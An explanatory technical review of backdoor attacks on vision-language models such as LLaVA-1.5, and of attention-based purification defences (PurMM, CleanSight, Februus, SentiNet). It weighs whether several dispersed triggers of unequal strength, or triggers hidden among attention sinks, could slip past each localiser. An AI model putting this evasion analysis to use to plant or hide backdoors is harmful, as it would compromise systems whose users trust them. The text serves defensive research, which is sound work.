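# Can several dispersed triggers defeat attention-based backdoor purification?

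## Backdoor triggers, visual tokens and the attacker who knows the defence

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker trains into a machine-learning model and that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a small black square on a photograph. The model behaves normally on other inputs, so ordinary testing does not reveal the backdoor. Some defences for vision models check each image while the model is in use. They measure how much attention the model gives to each part of the image, find the part that draws an abnormal amount (localisation), and erase or replace it before the model answers (purification). An attacker who knows this can respond with dispersal, which means putting several triggers, or parts of one trigger, in separate regions of the same image.

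Researchers disagree about whether using several dispersed triggers works against such defences. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, a 2025 survey by Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, says that defences which assume a compact, local trigger are "often bypassed" by distributed ones. *PurMM*, a paper on an attention-based defence by Jiang, Liang and colleagues (AAAI 2026), calls evasion by dispersing attention "infeasible", based on a test with two and three triggers per image.

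The conflict is less direct than it looks. The survey's sentence lists distributed triggers alongside blended, transformation-based and sample-specific ones, and cites no experiment. Elsewhere, Abbasi and colleagues use "distributed" for backdoors whose signal is spread through many layers of the network, through frequency bands, or through a slight warp of the whole picture. *EntropyScan* (2026) likewise includes "globally distributed perturbations" as a category in its review of attacks on vision-language models. These differ from three black squares on one photograph. The defences that the survey names at that point also come from work on image classifiers and don't include PurMM. On the other side, a test of two trigger arrangements can show that those two failed, but it can't establish infeasibility.

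### How poisoned data plants a backdoor

Most organisations that need a vision-language model fine-tune a general one on examples of their own task instead of training one from scratch. Each example has an image, a question and a correct answer. An attacker who can slip altered examples into this training data can plant a backdoor without modifying the model directly.

Jiang and colleagues use a plain version of the attack for most of their experiments. On one training image in ten they put a black square at the centre, with sides one-sixteenth of the image's height and width. For those images they replaced the correct answer with a fixed refusal, "I can't answer your question!". The stamping follows a simple rule, which a computer applies pixel by pixel:

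stamped image = image × (1 − M) + P × M

P is the pattern, here solid black. M is the mask, a grid of the same height and width as the image, with a 1 wherever the trigger goes and a 0 everywhere else. The image keeps its original pixels where M is 0 and takes the pattern's pixels where M is 1. The ones don't have to be adjacent, so an attacker who wants three triggers can use a mask with three separate regions of ones and leave the rest of the procedure unchanged.

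The same rule covers fainter triggers if the mask can take values between 0 and 1. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) present CleanSight, a defence that resembles PurMM, in *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models*. One attack they tested it against blends a Hello Kitty picture into the whole image at a ratio of 0.2, equivalent to a mask of 0.2 everywhere.

Fine-tuning then uses the usual cross-entropy loss, which falls as the model assigns more probability to the answers in the training set. The model can learn the trigger without any label for it, because the stamped examples all have the same answer, whatever their image and question, and only the square distinguishes them from the rest. The easiest way to fit the whole training set is to refuse when the square is present and answer properly when it is absent. The model learned to do this. With no defence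 running, it gave the refusal on 99.55% of stamped images from ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, and still answered 87.26% of the clean ones correctly.

The poisoning rate, the share of training examples that carry the trigger, differs a lot between studies. Jiang and colleagues used 10% by default. Zhang and colleagues poisoned 50% in their main experiments (1,500 of 3,000 examples), far more than an outsider contributing to someone else's dataset could usually manage, but they also tested rates as low as 0.1%.

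### From pixels to visual tokens

Both defences were tested mainly on LLaVA-1.5, an open model introduced in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023). It is small and old by now, but its design is easy to follow, and many later models share its basic structure of an image encoder, a connector and a language model.

LLaVA-1.5 makes the image square and resizes it to 336 by 336 pixels. Its encoder, a version of CLIP called ViT-L/14, cuts the square into patches 14 pixels on a side, which gives a 24 by 24 grid of 576 patches, and produces one vector for each patch. The connector then converts each vector into the format that the language model uses for words. In the original LLaVA, the connector was a single matrix multiplication (*Visual Instruction Tuning*, 2023); Liu and colleagues replaced it with a small two-layer network. The 576 converted vectors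 are the visual tokens. The model joins them to the tokens of the question in one sequence, from which the language model generates its answer token by token (*Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, 2024).

A visual token therefore represents one patch, but it also contains some information from other patches because the encoder mixes them before outputting its vectors.

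For a defence that works on tokens, the size of a trigger depends on how many patches of this grid it covers. On a 336-pixel image, a square trigger one-sixteenth as wide as the image measures 21 pixels on each side. Placed at the centre, it straddles the corner where four patches meet and covers about 56% of each. The trigger therefore appears in four of the image's 576 tokens, or 0.7%.

Other models divide the image differently. InternVL3.5 takes 448 by 448 pixel images and merges each two-by-two block of tokens into one, leaving 256 tokens, according to *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026). The same centred square would again touch four tokens, but fill only a quarter of each. LLaVA-NeXT instead encodes a large image as several separate views, with up to five views and 2,880 tokens in the configuration that *Don't Ask the LLM* (2026) used. A result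 about the number and spacing of triggers on LLaVA-1.5 may therefore not hold for a model with a coarser or finer grid.

### Attention divides a fixed total

When the language model processes a token, it draws on the tokens before it in unequal amounts, and attention is the set of weights that settles how much each one contributes. The model computes a score for every token it can draw on. To get the score, it multiplies the current token's vector by one learned matrix (the query matrix) and the other token's vector by a second (the key matrix), takes the dot product of the two results, and divides by a constant that depends on their length. A function called softmax then turns the scores s₁ to sₙ into weights:

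weight of token j = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₙ))

Every weight is positive and together they add up to one. A token can gain weight only if others lose it.

LLaVA-1.5 has 576 visual tokens. Ignoring the text, if all the scores are equal, each token gets 1/576 of the attention, about 0.17%. If the scores of the four trigger tokens rise by 5 and the rest stay the same, each trigger token gets exp(5), or roughly 148, times as much attention as a background token. The four together get 51% of the total, and each background token gets about half of what it had. The attention share of a chosen set of visual tokens is the fraction of the attention given to the image that falls on that set, so the trigger's attention share here is 51%. Because softmax exponentiates the scores, a modest change in them produces a very lopsided attention map.

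When the text is included again, the fixed total of attention is split among the system tokens (standing instructions at the start of the sequence), the visual tokens and the tokens of the user's question. A trigger can therefore draw attention away from the question as well as from the rest of the picture, and the image as a whole can receive more than its usual share.

A model also produces many attention maps. The 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 has 32 layers, each with several attention heads that compute scores with their own matrices. A trigger may dominate in some heads or layers and not stand out in others, so a defender has to decide which maps to read and how to combine them.

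### Measuring the attack and the defence

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the model gives the attacker's output. Clean performance is the model's score on inputs without a trigger, with the defence running. Recovery performance is its score on triggered inputs after purification, measured against the correct answers. For question answering, the score is usually a form of accuracy. For captions, Jiang and colleagues use CIDEr, which rates a caption by how closely it matches captions people wrote for the same image. Zhang and colleagues report much the same quantities under the names clean utility and poisoned utility.

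ASR alone is not enough to judge a defence, since blanking out every image could reduce it to zero and leave the model useless. DiffPure, a rival method in the PurMM experiments, adds noise to an image and then removes it with a generative model, in the hope of removing the trigger too. On captions for the Flickr30k photographs, it cut ASR from 83.0% to 36.8%, but it also lowered clean performance from 71.23 to 44.69, and captions on triggered images scored only 27.94. Jiang and colleagues also publish a combined trade-off score, the average of clean performance and 100 minus ASR, but it leaves out recovery.

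An ASR measured after purification also needs to be compared with the ASR of the same attack without the defence, because backdoors sometimes fail even on undefended models. On IconQA, a set of questions about abstract diagrams, the undefended LLaVA-1.5 gave the attacker's answer on only 84.4% of triggered inputs. If a new arrangement of triggers works only half the time without the defence, a low ASR after purification is due in large part to the weakness of the attack.

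### What the attacker controls and what the defender can see

An adaptive attacker knows the defence and designs the attack to defeat it. How much this knowledge helps depends on which parts of the training the attacker can access.

Some attackers can only supply data, for instance by planting images where a company will collect them, while someone else runs the fine-tuning with the ordinary loss. Such an attacker chooses the triggers' pattern, number and position, the answer that goes with them, and how many poisoned examples to submit. The attacker can disperse the triggers just by using a different mask, but can't directly control how much attention each one draws, because training determines that. At most, the attacker can test arrangements on a private copy of a public model and use the one that worked best.

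An attacker who controls the fine-tuning can do all of that and also change the loss. Published attacks already change it for other purposes. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes TrojVLM, which adds a term that keeps the model's output coherent and faithful to the image while the backdoor is active, and VLOOD, which adds one term to protect normal behaviour and another to keep poisoned answers consistent with the image. With the same access, an attacker could add a term that penalises attention to the trigger.

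Zhang and colleagues assume an attacker of this powerful kind, but one who can change only the parts meant for tuning. These are the connector or the LoRA modules, small added matrices that adjust a model while its original weights stay frozen. They reason that the encoder and the language model are public, so a defender can compare the delivered weights with the official release and catch any tampering. This restriction limits how the attacker can manipulate attention. An attacker who can tune only the connector has to influence attention through the visual tokens that enter the language model, because the query and key matrices stay fixed. LoRA modules on those matrices let the attacker directly change how the model computes attention scores. Some attacks fall outside these limits, such as BadVision, which *Under the Skin* (2026) lists as an attack on the vision encoder itself.

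The defender has nearly the same information about a query in either case. Jiang and colleagues assume that the defender deploys the model or sells access to it. The defender sees the incoming image and question and can read the model's internal values, including attention, but does not know what the trigger looks like or which output it produces. The defender also cannot retrain the model. CleanSight additionally needs a small set of clean examples (200 in the main tests) to learn what normal attention looks like. A customer who can only send queries and read answers can run neither defence.

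The larger difference is what the defender can know about the training. If the attacker only supplied data and the defender ran the fine-tuning, the defender still has the poisoned examples and can search them. *Under the Skin* mentions a method, BYE, that does this by filtering out training samples whose attention between image and text has abnormal entropy, a measure of how evenly the attention is spread. If the attacker ran the fine-tuning, the defender may have only the finished weights, with no record of the data or of any extra loss terms.

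The threat model in *PurMM* falls awkwardly between the two. Jiang and colleagues describe an adversary who poisons the fine-tuning data and then uploads the compromised model to a public hub such as Hugging Face. Anyone who can upload the finished model could also have changed the loss. Yet the two adaptive attacks used to support the word "infeasible" vary only the number and placement of the triggers, which is all that an attacker who only supplies data could do.

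## How attention and heatmaps locate a trigger

A defender can find a trigger without knowing what it looks like because a backdoored model processes it differently from the rest of the image. Jiang and colleagues compared attention maps for clean and triggered images at several depths of a 32-layer model. In the early layers, the maps looked alike, with attention spread broadly over the image. In the deeper layers, most of the attention on a triggered image went to the trigger, leaving less for the objects and scenery around it. They call this attention hijacking. They suggest this also explains why a backdoored model still works on clean images, because the early layers still extract ordinary visual features and the deep layers behave abnormally only when the trigger is present. The main text of *PurMM* supports these observations with example maps but doesn't give the trigger's share of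 attention at each layer.

In the middle layers of a vision-language model, the image normally gets much less attention than the words of the prompt. Zhang and colleagues found that on triggered images, attention to the image rose sharply and attention to the prompt fell, which they call attention stealing. When the trigger was a small patch, the visual tokens with abnormally high attention were the ones that covered the patch.

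They also tested whether the backdoor depends on this shift. While the model was running, they blended its attention to the image with a uniform distribution, in increasing proportions, until every visual token got the same weight. ASR dropped quickly as the uniform proportion increased, and the backdoor stopped working once attention was fully uniform, although the trigger's pixels were still in the image. Distorting the pixels instead barely lowered ASR on the same kind of model. So the backdoor depends on uneven attention, at least in a model that learned its trigger in the ordinary way, and an attacker who spreads attention too thinly risks disabling the attack.

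The two papers place the effect at different depths. Jiang and colleagues count layers 17 to 32 of LLaVA-1.5-7B as deep, while Zhang and colleagues examine layers 10 to 12. Both findings can be right, because one concerns which part of the image gets attention and the other concerns how much attention the whole image gets. Zhang and colleagues also tracked the model's preferred next word with the logit lens, which converts the model's internal state after each layer into word probabilities. On triggered images, the first word of the attacker's phrase gradually overtook the correct answer between about layer 24 and layer 32. This is consistent with the trigger influencing the text tokens in the middle layers and taking over the output later.

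### Grad-CAM and SentiNet

Defences for image classifiers exploited the same weakness before defences for vision-language models did. These classifiers were convolutional networks, which have no attention weights of this kind, so the defences used a heatmap method called Grad-CAM.

The last convolutional layer of such a network outputs a stack of feature maps, small grids that each respond to some visual pattern. Grad-CAM estimates how much each cell of the grid contributed to the score y of the predicted class. It does this in two steps:

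weight of map k = average over all cells (i, j) of ∂y / ∂Aₖ(i, j)

heat(i, j) = max(0, Σₖ weight of map k × Aₖ(i, j))

Aₖ(i, j) is the value of map k at cell (i, j). The derivative in the first line is how much the class score would change if that value rose slightly. A map whose activity raises the score therefore gets a positive weight. The second line adds up the weighted maps and sets negative results to zero, leaving only the evidence for the predicted class. The heatmap has the same resolution as the feature maps, which is much lower than the image's.

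Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino (2018), in *SentiNet*, used this heatmap to pick out a suspicious region and then tested the region on other images. Their method first has to separate the trigger from ordinary objects. In a face-recognition network, for example, the heatmap for the attacker's class covered both the trigger and the person's real face. SentiNet deals with this as follows:

1. It divides the image into segments, classifies each one, and keeps the two most confident classes other than the model's prediction. These are guesses at what else the image contains.
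2. It computes a heatmap for the prediction and for each of the two other classes, and turns each heatmap into a mask by keeping every cell above 15% of that heatmap's maximum.
3. It subtracts the other classes' masks from the prediction's mask. In the face example, this removes the face and leaves the trigger. It also keeps the original mask as a candidate.
4. It pastes the remaining region onto a set of clean images, 100 in most of the tests, and counts how many of them the model now assigns to the suspicious class.
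5. It repeats the pasting with random noise in the same shape, and records the model's average confidence.

The last step distinguishes triggers from large, harmless objects, which can also change the model's answer when pasted onto other images because they cover what was there. Noise of the same shape would cover it too, and the model's confidence would fall. A real trigger changes the answer on most images, but replacing it with noise has little effect. SentiNet fits a curve to the results for clean images and flags an input that falls too far outside it.

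Chou and colleagues restrict their threat model to attacks confined to "a small contiguous portion of an image". Their algorithm doesn't enforce this, because a heatmap thresholded at 15% can contain several separate regions. They tested it with two adversarial patches, which can fool a model that has no backdoor, and the masks covered both patches 97.4% of the time. They still list disjoint patches among the attacks that need further study.

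SentiNet's task is also easier than a purifier's. It only has to decide whether an image is suspicious, so finding one of two triggers is enough if that trigger works alone. If a purifier finds only one of the two, the other stays in the image and can still activate the backdoor. SentiNet's high detection rates are therefore weak evidence that the same heatmap would be good enough for purification.

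The grid limits how precisely a heatmap can locate a trigger. SentiNet did worse on a road-sign detector than on the other networks, and Chou and colleagues attribute this to the detector's coarser grid, which was 12 by 12, compared with 16 by 16 for the face-recognition network. The masks were more likely to include unrelated parts of the image. On a coarse grid, two triggers placed close together will also probably merge into one hot area.

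### A cut relative to the hottest point

*Februus* (Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2019) uses this kind of heatmap for purification. It computes a Grad-CAM heatmap for the predicted class and scales it to run from 0 to 1. A "sensitivity parameter" determines how much of the heatmap to remove. Februus then fills the gap with a generative model and classifies the image again.

Doan and colleagues set the sensitivity once for each task. They used 0.7 for CIFAR10 (small photographs of objects and animals) and VGGFace2 (faces), 0.8 for German traffic signs and 0.5 for Belgian ones. These were the largest values that kept the loss of accuracy on held-out test images below 2%. The calibration therefore depends on how much of an ordinary image Februus can remove and restore, not on the trigger.

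If the sensitivity is a cut on the scaled heatmap, the rule is:

remove cell u if heat(u) / (highest heat in the image) ≥ 0.7

Suppose an image has two triggers whose peaks on the scaled heatmap are 1.0 and 0.6. Februus removes the area around the first peak but leaves the second trigger intact, because none of its cells reaches 0.7. The second trigger may be able to activate the backdoor alone. Februus misses it because the heatmap is scaled to the hottest point in the image, which belongs to the first trigger. If the attacker had used only the second trigger, its peak would have been scaled to 1.0 and Februus would have removed it.

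Februus may not work the way the example suggests. The main text of the paper never writes the rule as an inequality, and it equates the maximum sensitivity with the largest region that Februus can remove and restore. Under a cut at 0.7, however, raising the value would shrink the region. A cut at 1 minus the sensitivity would fit the description better. The thresholds would then be 0.3 for CIFAR10 and VGGFace2, 0.2 for the German signs and 0.5 for the Belgian ones, and a second trigger with a peak of 0.6 would be above all of them. The weakness would still exist, but the attacker would need a larger difference in heat between the triggers. SentiNet's cut at 15% has a milder form of the same weakness, since it misses only triggers with less than 15% of the highest heat.

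Under either reading, the rule doesn't require a single contiguous region. Doan and colleagues trained their restoration model on several gaps at random positions, and Februus removed both pieces of a trigger they had split in two. This result is consistent with the example above, because two similar pieces are likely to have similar peaks, in which case even a strict cutoff catches both.

A relative cut also produces false alarms on clean images. Scaling sets the highest point of any heatmap with positive values to 1, so Februus removes part of every image, clean or not, and relies on the restoration step to repair the damage. Running the localiser again on the restored image would expose a leftover trigger, which would now be the hottest point, but it would also remove a second region from every clean image.

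### PurMM: clustering attention in every layer

PurMM replaces the heatmap with the attention weights inside the language model. Jiang and colleagues describe a localiser that works in five steps:

1. The model answers the question as usual, and the defence records the attention weights. In each layer it averages them over the heads. The result is a table in which Ā(i, j) is the attention that token i gives to token j.
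2. For each visual token j, it averages the attention from that token and all later ones, the only tokens that can draw on it. In a sequence of T tokens the average is v(j) = [Ā(j, j) + Ā(j+1, j) + … + Ā(T, j)] / (T − j + 1).
3. It sorts these averages into K groups with k-means, an algorithm that looks for groups whose members lie close to the group's mean. It flags all the tokens in the group with the highest mean.
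4. It takes the union over layers, so a token counts as suspicious if any layer flagged it.
5. It filters this set. Around every token flagged in the second half of the layers, it marks the 3 by 3 block of the image grid centred on that token. Suspicious tokens outside all of these blocks drop out.

If Fₗ is the set of tokens flagged in layer l, and N(F) is the set of all tokens in the 3 by 3 blocks around F, the result for a 32-layer model is:

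located trigger = (F₁ ∪ F₂ ∪ … ∪ F₃₂) ∩ N(F₁₇ ∪ … ∪ F₃₂)

The filter matters because the union alone includes many tokens that aren't part of the trigger. When Jiang and colleagues removed the filter, recovery performance on the Flickr30k captions fell from 65.37 to 47.53. A token flagged in a deep layer is the centre of its own block, so the filter always keeps it. The filter can discard only tokens that were flagged in early layers and have no deep-layer detection next to them.

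PurMM isn't limited to a single region. The top group in a layer can contain tokens from anywhere in the image, and the union can add more. But if two triggers are more than a cell apart, each must be detected in at least one deep layer. Detecting one trigger there doesn't help locate a distant one that stands out only in the early layers.

The grouping step also applies a relative cutoff, though a less obvious one than Februus uses. A trigger's contrast is its mean attention per token divided by the attention a background token gets. Suppose two triggers cover four tokens each and have contrasts of 60 and 36, the same ratio of 0.6 as before, while the other 568 tokens all have a value of 1. With two groups, k-means puts both triggers in the top one, because the squared deviations from the group means then add up to 1,152, against about 4,870 if the weaker trigger joins the background. With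 three groups, each level gets its own group, and PurMM flags only the stronger trigger in that layer.

The number of groups could therefore determine whether the weaker trigger survives, but the main text of *PurMM* doesn't give that number. Even with two groups, the weaker trigger in this simplified case joins the top group only if its attention above the background level is at least about 41% of the stronger trigger's. It would not join if those values were 20 and 60, for example.

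Jiang and colleagues replaced k-means with two other clustering algorithms, DBSCAN and a Gaussian mixture model. Recovery on ScienceQA was 83.94 with k-means, 83.29 with DBSCAN and 78.33 with the mixture model, and they conclude that the choice hardly matters. But they tested this with one trigger, and one strongly attended region against a dim background is easy for any clustering method to separate. The comparison doesn't show how the methods would divide two triggers of unequal strength.

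The union over layers makes PurMM more robust than the single-layer calculation suggests. The triggers' order can vary between layers, and the weaker one needs to reach the top group in only one of the 16 layers in the second half of the model. An attacker therefore has to make one trigger weaker than the other by a wide enough margin in all 16 of those layers, not just on average.

A trigger's position may also affect how easily it is found. Early tokens divide their attention among fewer tokens, so each of those receives a larger share, and the average in step 2 includes these early rows. Suppose the sequence has 650 tokens, the image occupies positions 36 to 611, and every token divides its attention evenly. The first visual token, at the top left, would then receive about three times as much attention on average as the last one, at the bottom right. Real attention is far from even, so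 this is only a rough estimate. Still, the formula seems to make triggers near the bottom of an image a little harder to find.

Like Februus, PurMM does not check whether an image contains a trigger. Some group always has the highest mean, so clean images lose tokens too, and clean accuracy on ScienceQA fell by 2.63 points, to 84.63%.

### CleanSight: comparing each head with clean images

CleanSight separates the question of whether there is a trigger from the question of where it is. For the first, Zhang and colleagues compute a ratio for each attention head h in layer l:

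S(l, h) = (attention to all visual tokens) / (attention to all prompt tokens)

The ratio compares the attention that the last token in the sequence, from which the model produces the next word, gives to the image and to the prompt. It excludes attention to the system tokens. A head that gives 30% of its attention to the image and 20% to the prompt has a ratio of 1.5. If a trigger shifts 10 percentage points from the prompt to the image, the ratio rises to 4.

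For LLaVA-1.5-7B, CleanSight uses layers 10, 11 and 12, which have 32 heads each and so give 96 ratios per image. Zhang and colleagues start at layer 10 because an earlier study, which disabled the attention between image and text one layer at a time, found that visual information begins to affect the text tokens at roughly that layer. A defender with a different model would have to repeat the analysis to find the right layers.

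Next, CleanSight compares the 96 ratios with those from its 200 clean examples. It computes the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of each ratio over the clean set. For a new image with ratios s₁ to s₉₆, the distance from normal is:

d = √[((s₁ − μ₁)/σ₁)² + … + ((s₉₆ − μ₉₆)/σ₉₆)²]

Zhang and colleagues call this a whitened distance. Dividing by σ stops heads that vary a lot on ordinary images from dominating the total, though the formula doesn't correct for heads that tend to rise and fall together. CleanSight treats an image as triggered if its distance exceeds the 99th percentile of the distances for clean images.

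A trigger can be detectable even if it affects only a few heads. On a typical clean image, each squared term averages about 1, so d is near √96, or 9.8. If a trigger shifts eight of the heads by five standard deviations each, it adds 8 × 25 = 200 to the sum, and d rises to about 17. Averaging the heads first would dilute this signal. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, the ratios for separate heads distinguished triggered from clean images more reliably than the averaged ratios.

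The distance doesn't depend on where in the image the attention goes. The numerator of each ratio sums the attention on all visual tokens, so one trigger with 30% of the attention and three triggers with 10% each give the same value. Dispersing the trigger doesn't by itself lower the distance, so to get past this step the attacker has to reduce the total attention that moves from the prompt to the image.

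CleanSight looks for the trigger's location only after it has raised the alarm. It takes the last of its three layers and selects every visual token that gets more than a fixed amount of attention τ from at least one head:

located trigger = {visual tokens j : maximum over heads h of a(h, j) > τ}

Here a(h, j) is the attention that head h gives to token j. Taking the maximum over heads selects every token that exceeds τ in at least one head, so this localiser doesn't assume a contiguous region either. It also avoids the relative cut, so a token with 0.6 times the attention of the strongest one can still exceed τ. Softmax makes two triggers compete for the same total attention, but the weaker one escapes only if it falls below the threshold in every head of that layer.

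How precisely this locates a trigger depends on the threshold τ. The paper uses 0.0001 in its main settings but recommends 0.001 in its experiment on the threshold. At 0.0001, a single head that spreads just over 5.8% of its attention evenly across the 576 visual tokens would put every one of them over the threshold. At 0.001, this would take about 58%. With the lower setting, CleanSight may therefore catch a dispersed trigger partly by removing a large part of the image, and much less by locating the trigger.

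In the threshold experiment, Zhang and colleagues assumed a perfect detector and varied only τ. The attack that blends a faint picture into the whole image stopped working only at a slightly lower threshold than the others, which they attribute to its attention being spread over more tokens. At a threshold of about 0.001, ASR was close to zero for this attack as well. So spreading a trigger does reduce the attention on each token, but in this case a low enough fixed threshold still worked.

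CleanSight's weak point is that it runs the distance test first and removes nothing from an image that passes, even if a map of the individual tokens would clearly show the trigger. PurMM has no such test, so it avoids this problem but handles clean images less well.

### Attention sinks

High attention to a visual token is fairly common in ordinary models, although both attention-based localisers rely on it being unusual. *See What You Are Told* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes visual tokens that draw a lot of attention in LLaVA-1.5-7B and similar models despite having nothing to do with the question. In one example, when the model was processing the word "banana", much of its attention went to patches that didn't show a banana. Within an image, the same patches kept drawing attention whichever word the model was processing. Kang and colleagues call these tokens visual attention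 sinks, after a similar effect in language models, where the start-of-text marker and some punctuation marks draw a lot of attention while contributing little.

A token's internal state is a long list of numbers, and a sink can be recognised by extremely large values at a few particular positions in that list. In LLaVA-1.5-7B these are positions 1415 and 2533, the same two as in the language model it was built from. Kang and colleagues count a token as a sink if either value, ignoring its sign, is at least 20 times the root mean square of the whole list. By this measure, sinks appear in the early layers and persist to the last. In two sets of photographs, about 90.5% and 93.7% of sinks fell on the background, compared with 82.9% and 90.5% of all visual tokens, so sinks are only slightly more likely to fall there.

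The attention that sinks receive has little effect on the answer. When Kang and colleagues blocked the text tokens from attending to the sinks, the model performed almost as well as before. Blocking the same number of randomly chosen visual tokens caused a significant drop in performance.

Kang and colleagues didn't study backdoors, so the effect of sinks on a trigger localiser has to be inferred. In PurMM, they would most likely cause false alarms. A clean image has no trigger to fill the top group, and sinks are obvious candidates for it. The filter wouldn't remove them, because sinks persist through the deep layers and PurMM keeps every deep-layer detection. The damage may be small, given how little the model relies on these tokens, which could be one reason why PurMM loses only a few points of clean accuracy. The comparison isn't exact, though, because Kang and colleagues blocked attention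 from the text to the sinks, whereas PurMM erases the tokens before they enter the language model, and the model might then use other patches as sinks.

A sink could also hide a trigger, which would be more serious for the defender. If four sink tokens get 100 times the background attention and a four-token trigger gets 30 times, k-means with two groups would put the sinks in the top group and leave the trigger with the background, by the same calculation as for two unequal triggers. This evidently happens rarely with one trigger, or at least not in all the deep layers at once, since PurMM reduced ASR on ScienceQA to 0.84%. But if the attention that one trigger used to get is split among several, each trigger's attention falls closer to the level of the sinks, or below it. An attacker could then benefit from dispersal even if all the triggers were equally strong.

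CleanSight should handle sinks better at the detection stage. The 200 clean images it uses to compute each head's mean and standard deviation also contain sinks, so those statistics already include the extra attention. This helps only to the extent that those images resemble the ones users send. After CleanSight flags an input, its fixed threshold will probably select the sinks along with the trigger, but stronger attention to one cannot remove the other from the selection.

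Grad-CAM has a different partial safeguard. It weights each feature map by its effect on the class score, so strong activity that doesn't affect the answer adds little heat. Attention weights don't measure this effect, and the sinks show that a token can have a high weight and contribute almost nothing. A defender could use Kang and colleagues' measure to set sinks aside before clustering, but neither PurMM nor CleanSight does this. It would be safe only if trigger tokens in a backdoored model stay below the measure's cut-off of 20. If fine-tuning pushed them above it, they would be set aside as sinks and the trigger would not be removed.

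## How the located region is removed, and what removal misses

After a defence has picked out the suspect pixels or tokens, it has to stop them from affecting the answer. Februus does this in the image itself, PurMM at the language model's input, and CleanSight partway through the language model. The stage matters because the model mixes information between patches, so a defence that acts late may erase the trigger's tokens after other tokens have already picked up information from them.

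### Erasing pixels, tokens or attention

Februus covers the suspect region with a grey box and then uses a generative adversarial network (GAN) to paint in what was probably behind it, because leaving the box in place can lower the classifier's accuracy by as much as 10%. A GAN trains a generator, which produces images, against a discriminator, which learns to tell them from real ones. Doan and colleagues use two discriminators, one for the whole picture and one for the filled area, so that the repair fits its surroundings and looks right close up. Training needs only unlabelled images.

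The classifier then runs again on the repaired image, so it receives nothing from the erased pixels. With one trigger per image, ASR fell from 100% to between 0% and 0.25% on the four datasets, and accuracy on the repaired images was within half a percentage point of an uninfected model's.

PurMM lets the encoder and the connector process the complete image, trigger included, and then sets the vectors of the suspect tokens to zero:

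new vector of token i = 0 if token i is suspect, and its old vector otherwise

The model answers the question again from the altered tokens. Every query takes two runs because PurMM needs the first to collect the attention maps. The zeroed tokens keep their places in the sequence but carry no image content into the language model. The other tokens are unchanged, so they keep whatever the encoder mixed into them from the trigger's patches.

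CleanSight doesn't change the tokens. In every layer after the twelfth, it adds a large negative number b to the attention score of each flagged token before the softmax:

weight of flagged token j ∝ exp(sⱼ + b)

If b is −20, for example, the token's weight relative to the unflagged ones shrinks by a factor of nearly 500 million. The remaining tokens receive the attention it used to get, and the block applies to every later word of the answer. CleanSight needs only one run, but the first 12 layers process the trigger normally, so the question's words and the visual tokens that come after the trigger in the sequence can take information from it in those layers.

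### Results with a single trigger

PurMM's best result with its default trigger, the centred black square, is on LLaVA-1.5 with ScienceQA. ASR fell from 99.55% to 0.84%. Recovery performance rose from 0.35% to 83.94%, less than a point below the 84.63% the defended model scored on clean images, so the model almost always answered as if the square weren't there. In the same setting, ASR after purification was 0.45% with a pixel pattern and 5.80% with a logo. Jiang and colleagues attribute the logo's higher ASR to it blending in with the image content. With the black square, ASR after purification was 4.04% on IconQA and 5.40% on Flickr30k, the other two datasets used with LLaVA.

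The same defence did much worse on InternVL2.5-8B, a stronger model. It reduced ASR from 97.47% to 8.53% on ScienceQA, from 93.07% to 31.52% on IconQA and from 85.50% to 27.30% on Flickr30k. On the last two datasets, about a third of the otherwise successful attacks survived, even with only one trigger in the image. *PurMM* claims the lowest ASR in every setting, but its results contradict this for InternVL2.5 on Flickr30k, where DiffPure reduced ASR to 22.40%. However, DiffPure did far more damage to clean captions, scoring 35.10 against PurMM's 46.19.

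*PurMM* doesn't explain the gap between the models in its main text. One possible cause is InternVL's coarser token grid, on which the trigger fills a smaller part of each token. Tiling could also be responsible, because InternVL2.5 can cut a large image into tiles and add a reduced copy of the whole image. If Jiang and colleagues left tiling on, a single square trigger would have appeared in two separate parts of the token sequence, and PurMM's filter, which assumes one square grid, would have treated the wrong tokens as neighbours. Whatever the cause, a good result against several triggers on LLaVA wouldn't carry over to a model on which a single trigger often survives purification.

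CleanSight's results are more even. Zhang and colleagues tested six attacks on each of four datasets, implanting the backdoors by tuning LLaVA-1.5's connector. ASR was zero in 15 of the 24 combinations and below 5% in the rest. TrojVLM, which tries to keep the answer faithful to the image, had the highest ASR on three of the datasets, between 3.14% and 4.74%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that it shifts attention less, making its tokens harder to find. When they implanted the backdoor through LoRA instead of the connector, ASR for the patch trigger was 5.08%. On Qwen3-VL, a newer model family, ASR was zero at all four sizes from 2 to 32 billion parameters, for a patch, a blended picture and an invisible trigger that differs from image to image.

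Both papers compare their defence with purifiers that treat the image before the model sees it, without using the model's attention:

- ZIP blurs the image or removes its colour to destroy the trigger, then uses a diffusion model to restore the lost detail.
- SampDetox adds light noise everywhere, uses structural similarity to find visible triggers, adds heavier noise there and then denoises the result.
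- BDMAE hides random patches, restores them with a network trained to fill gaps, and replaces the patches that look least like their restored versions.

SampDetox and BDMAE also partly localise the trigger, so only ZIP treats the whole image alike. The table gives ASR after each defence, with clean performance in brackets. The ScienceQA and Flickr30k columns come from Jiang and colleagues' tests with the black square, and the VQAv2 and COCO columns come from Zhang and colleagues' tests with a 30-pixel patch. All the tests used LLaVA-1.5. VQAv2 is a set of questions about photographs, and the COCO task is captioning.

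| Defence | ScienceQA | Flickr30k | VQAv2 | COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.55 (87.26) | 83.00 (71.23) | 100 (62.89) | 99.22 (135.70) |
| ZIP | 74.91 (73.53) | 20.30 (54.54) | 80.47 (59.38) | 34.25 (125.79) |
| SampDetox | 92.17 (83.09) | 62.10 (54.68) | 94.53 (61.59) | 40.62 (138.48) |
| BDMAE | not tested | not tested | 88.28 (29.30) | 26.95 (128.75) |
| PurMM | 0.84 (84.63) | 5.40 (66.22) | not tested | not tested |
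| CleanSight | not tested | not tested | 0 (62.63) | 0 (133.28) |

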